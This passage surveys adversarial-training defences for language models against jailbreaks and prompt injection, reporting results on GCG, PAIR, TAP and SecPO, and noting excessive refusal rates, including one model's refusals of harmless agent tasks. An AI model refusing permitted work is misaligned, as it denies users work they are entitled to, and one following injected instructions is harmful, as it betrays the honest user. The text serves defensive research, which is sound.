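A newer defence seems to need much less variety in its training examples. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a method that learns which attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information between tokens, to rescale. The model rejected 96.4% of attacks on average when its harmful training examples were all plain requests without jailbreaks, and 96.6% when they also included human-written jailbreaks and GCG prompts. The rate of excessive refusal was about 10% in both cases. This suggests that the part of the model being trained can matter as much as the range of attacks, although the average rejection rate can be high even if one attack works well.

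### Model size and the cost of attack

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) varied model size, adversarial training and the amount of computation used for attacks, whereas most jailbreak studies compare a few models at one level of attack. They turned language models into classifiers for tasks such as spam detection. This made success easy to measure, because an attack on a classifier succeeds when it changes a correct prediction. The Pythia and Qwen2.5 models they used ranged from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters.

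Increasing model size alone didn't reliably make models more robust. On the film review task, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On the spam task, however, making a model more than 50 times larger increased the attack's success rate.

Adversarial training was more dependable. In each round, the researchers attacked 200 new examples using the model's current weights, then trained on a mixture of clean and attacked text. GCG's success rate fell from over 90% to under 20% on several tasks within five rounds. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach the same robustness, but more computation overall.

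Attackers can also spend more. Howe and colleagues measured how much computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate as the defender trains for longer. On a plot with logarithmic scales, the relationship was roughly a straight line, which corresponds to

$$A = c\,D^{s}$$

where A is the attacker's computation, D is the defender's and s is the slope of the line. The slope was below 1 at every model size they studied. If s were 0.5, for example, the defender would have to spend four times as much to double the attacker's cost. Larger models shifted the line in the defender's favour, so sufficiently large ones might eventually cost more to attack than to defend, but this extrapolates beyond the models tested.

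The same study shows how far protection spreads when the training attack stays fixed:

- Training on GCG protected well against BEAST, a weaker black-box attack that also adds tokens to the end of the text.
- Training on random tokens gave small models some protection against GCG. Its success fell from over 95% to under 75%, but larger models benefited less.
- When GCG inserted its tokens 90% of the way through the text, large models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving.
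- When GCG put its tokens at the beginning, no model was reliably protected.

The last two results isolate the effect of coverage better than a comparison between R2D2 and embedding training, because the attack algorithm stays the same and only the position of the tokens changes. But the researchers ran only one test per model with tokens at the beginning, because it took a lot of compute.

A change in length is easier to handle. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) finds that training on short strings of added tokens can protect against much longer ones. In a simplified model, the error bound increases with

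$$\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}$$

where M is the number of added tokens. If the attacker uses four times as many tokens, the defender only has to double the length used in training to keep this ratio constant. Attack success on real language models also rose with the ratio. Like the shortened malware attacks, this is a cheaper version of the expected attack, so the result doesn't extend to rewording.

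### Training on a query-based search

The clearest test of training against query attacks comes from prompt injection, where the user is honest but an attacker has planted instructions in a document or web page. The attack succeeds if the model follows them. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) started from Meta-SecAlign, an existing defence that trains on injections made from a fixed template. Against the Meta-SecAlign version of Llama 3.1 8B, fixed attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time, but two query-based searches with up to 800 tries succeeded 89.1% and 84.6% of the time.

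Chen and colleagues instead ran PAIR during training. For each example, PAIR made 240 attempts against the current weights, and the model trained on the best injection. Training took 18 hours on 16 GPUs. They also tried perturbing embeddings, which was faster and had worked against many jailbreaks, but found it ineffective against injections.

They changed the loss too. Meta-SecAlign uses a loss called DPO, which teaches the model to prefer an answer to the user's task, y_w, over an answer to the planted instruction, y_l. It also keeps the model close to its undefended version p₀ on injected inputs, which is the behaviour the defender wants to remove. The new loss compares the model's behaviour on an injected input x̃ with that of p₀ on the same input before the injection, x:

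$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)]\big), \qquad \rho(y)=\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid \tilde{x})}{p_0(y\mid x)}$$

Here σ maps the difference to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to it. DPO is the same formula with x̃ in place of x in the denominator. For any single example, both losses push the weights in the same direction, but the new loss pushes harder when the injection strongly affected the undefended model.

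The test used three attacks absent from training. Two were searches, and the third trained a separate language model to write injections, with ten tries per example.

| Model and test attack | Undefended | Fixed injections, DPO | PAIR injections, DPO | PAIR injections, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, genetic search | 100% | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TAP | 100% | 84.6% | 31.9% | 12.2% |
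| Llama 3.1 8B, trained attacker | 98.7% | 95.1% | 23.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, genetic search | 100% | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, TAP | 100% | 90.1% | 46.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, trained attacker | 98.1% | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |

Stronger training attacks and a better loss both contributed to the protection. Protection against TAP is less surprising than protection against the trained attacker, because TAP resembles the training attack. Instructions written into images also succeeded 0% of the time against the Qwen model, compared with 77–100% against the undefended and Meta-SecAlign versions.

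The Qwen results test decoupled training, because Chen and colleagues trained Qwen on the injections that PAIR had found against Llama. After DPO on these stored injections, both searches still succeeded against Qwen about half the time, but the new loss made Qwen nearly as robust as Llama. PubDef's failure against query-based attacks therefore doesn't mean that every defence trained on stored perturbations must fail.

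This protection did not require more refusals. Average scores on six benchmarks of ordinary tasks rose from 46.9% to 47.5% for Llama and from 88.9% to 89.1% for Qwen. Prompt injection may be easier to handle than jailbreaks in this respect, because every attacked input still contains a legitimate task whose answer can serve as the correct output in training.

The protection also carried over from short written tasks to agents that use tools. On 80 agent tasks, the genetic search succeeded 8.8% of the time against the new Qwen model and 78.8% of the time against Meta-SecAlign's. The average successful attack took 227 queries, up from 109.

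Evidence from the largest laboratories is harder to interpret because their methods for large-scale adversarial training against injection are proprietary. On another agent benchmark, fixed injections succeeded 7.6% of the time against the new Qwen model, 8.1% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 20.8% against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but each model ran inside different software. Excessive refusals can also affect such comparisons. Claude Opus 5.0 completed 70.0% of a set of harmless agent tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 83.3%, and Chen and colleagues attribute much of the difference to Claude's refusals. They don't consider prompt injection solved, because attackers who adapt to a defence have broken earlier defences that looked secure.
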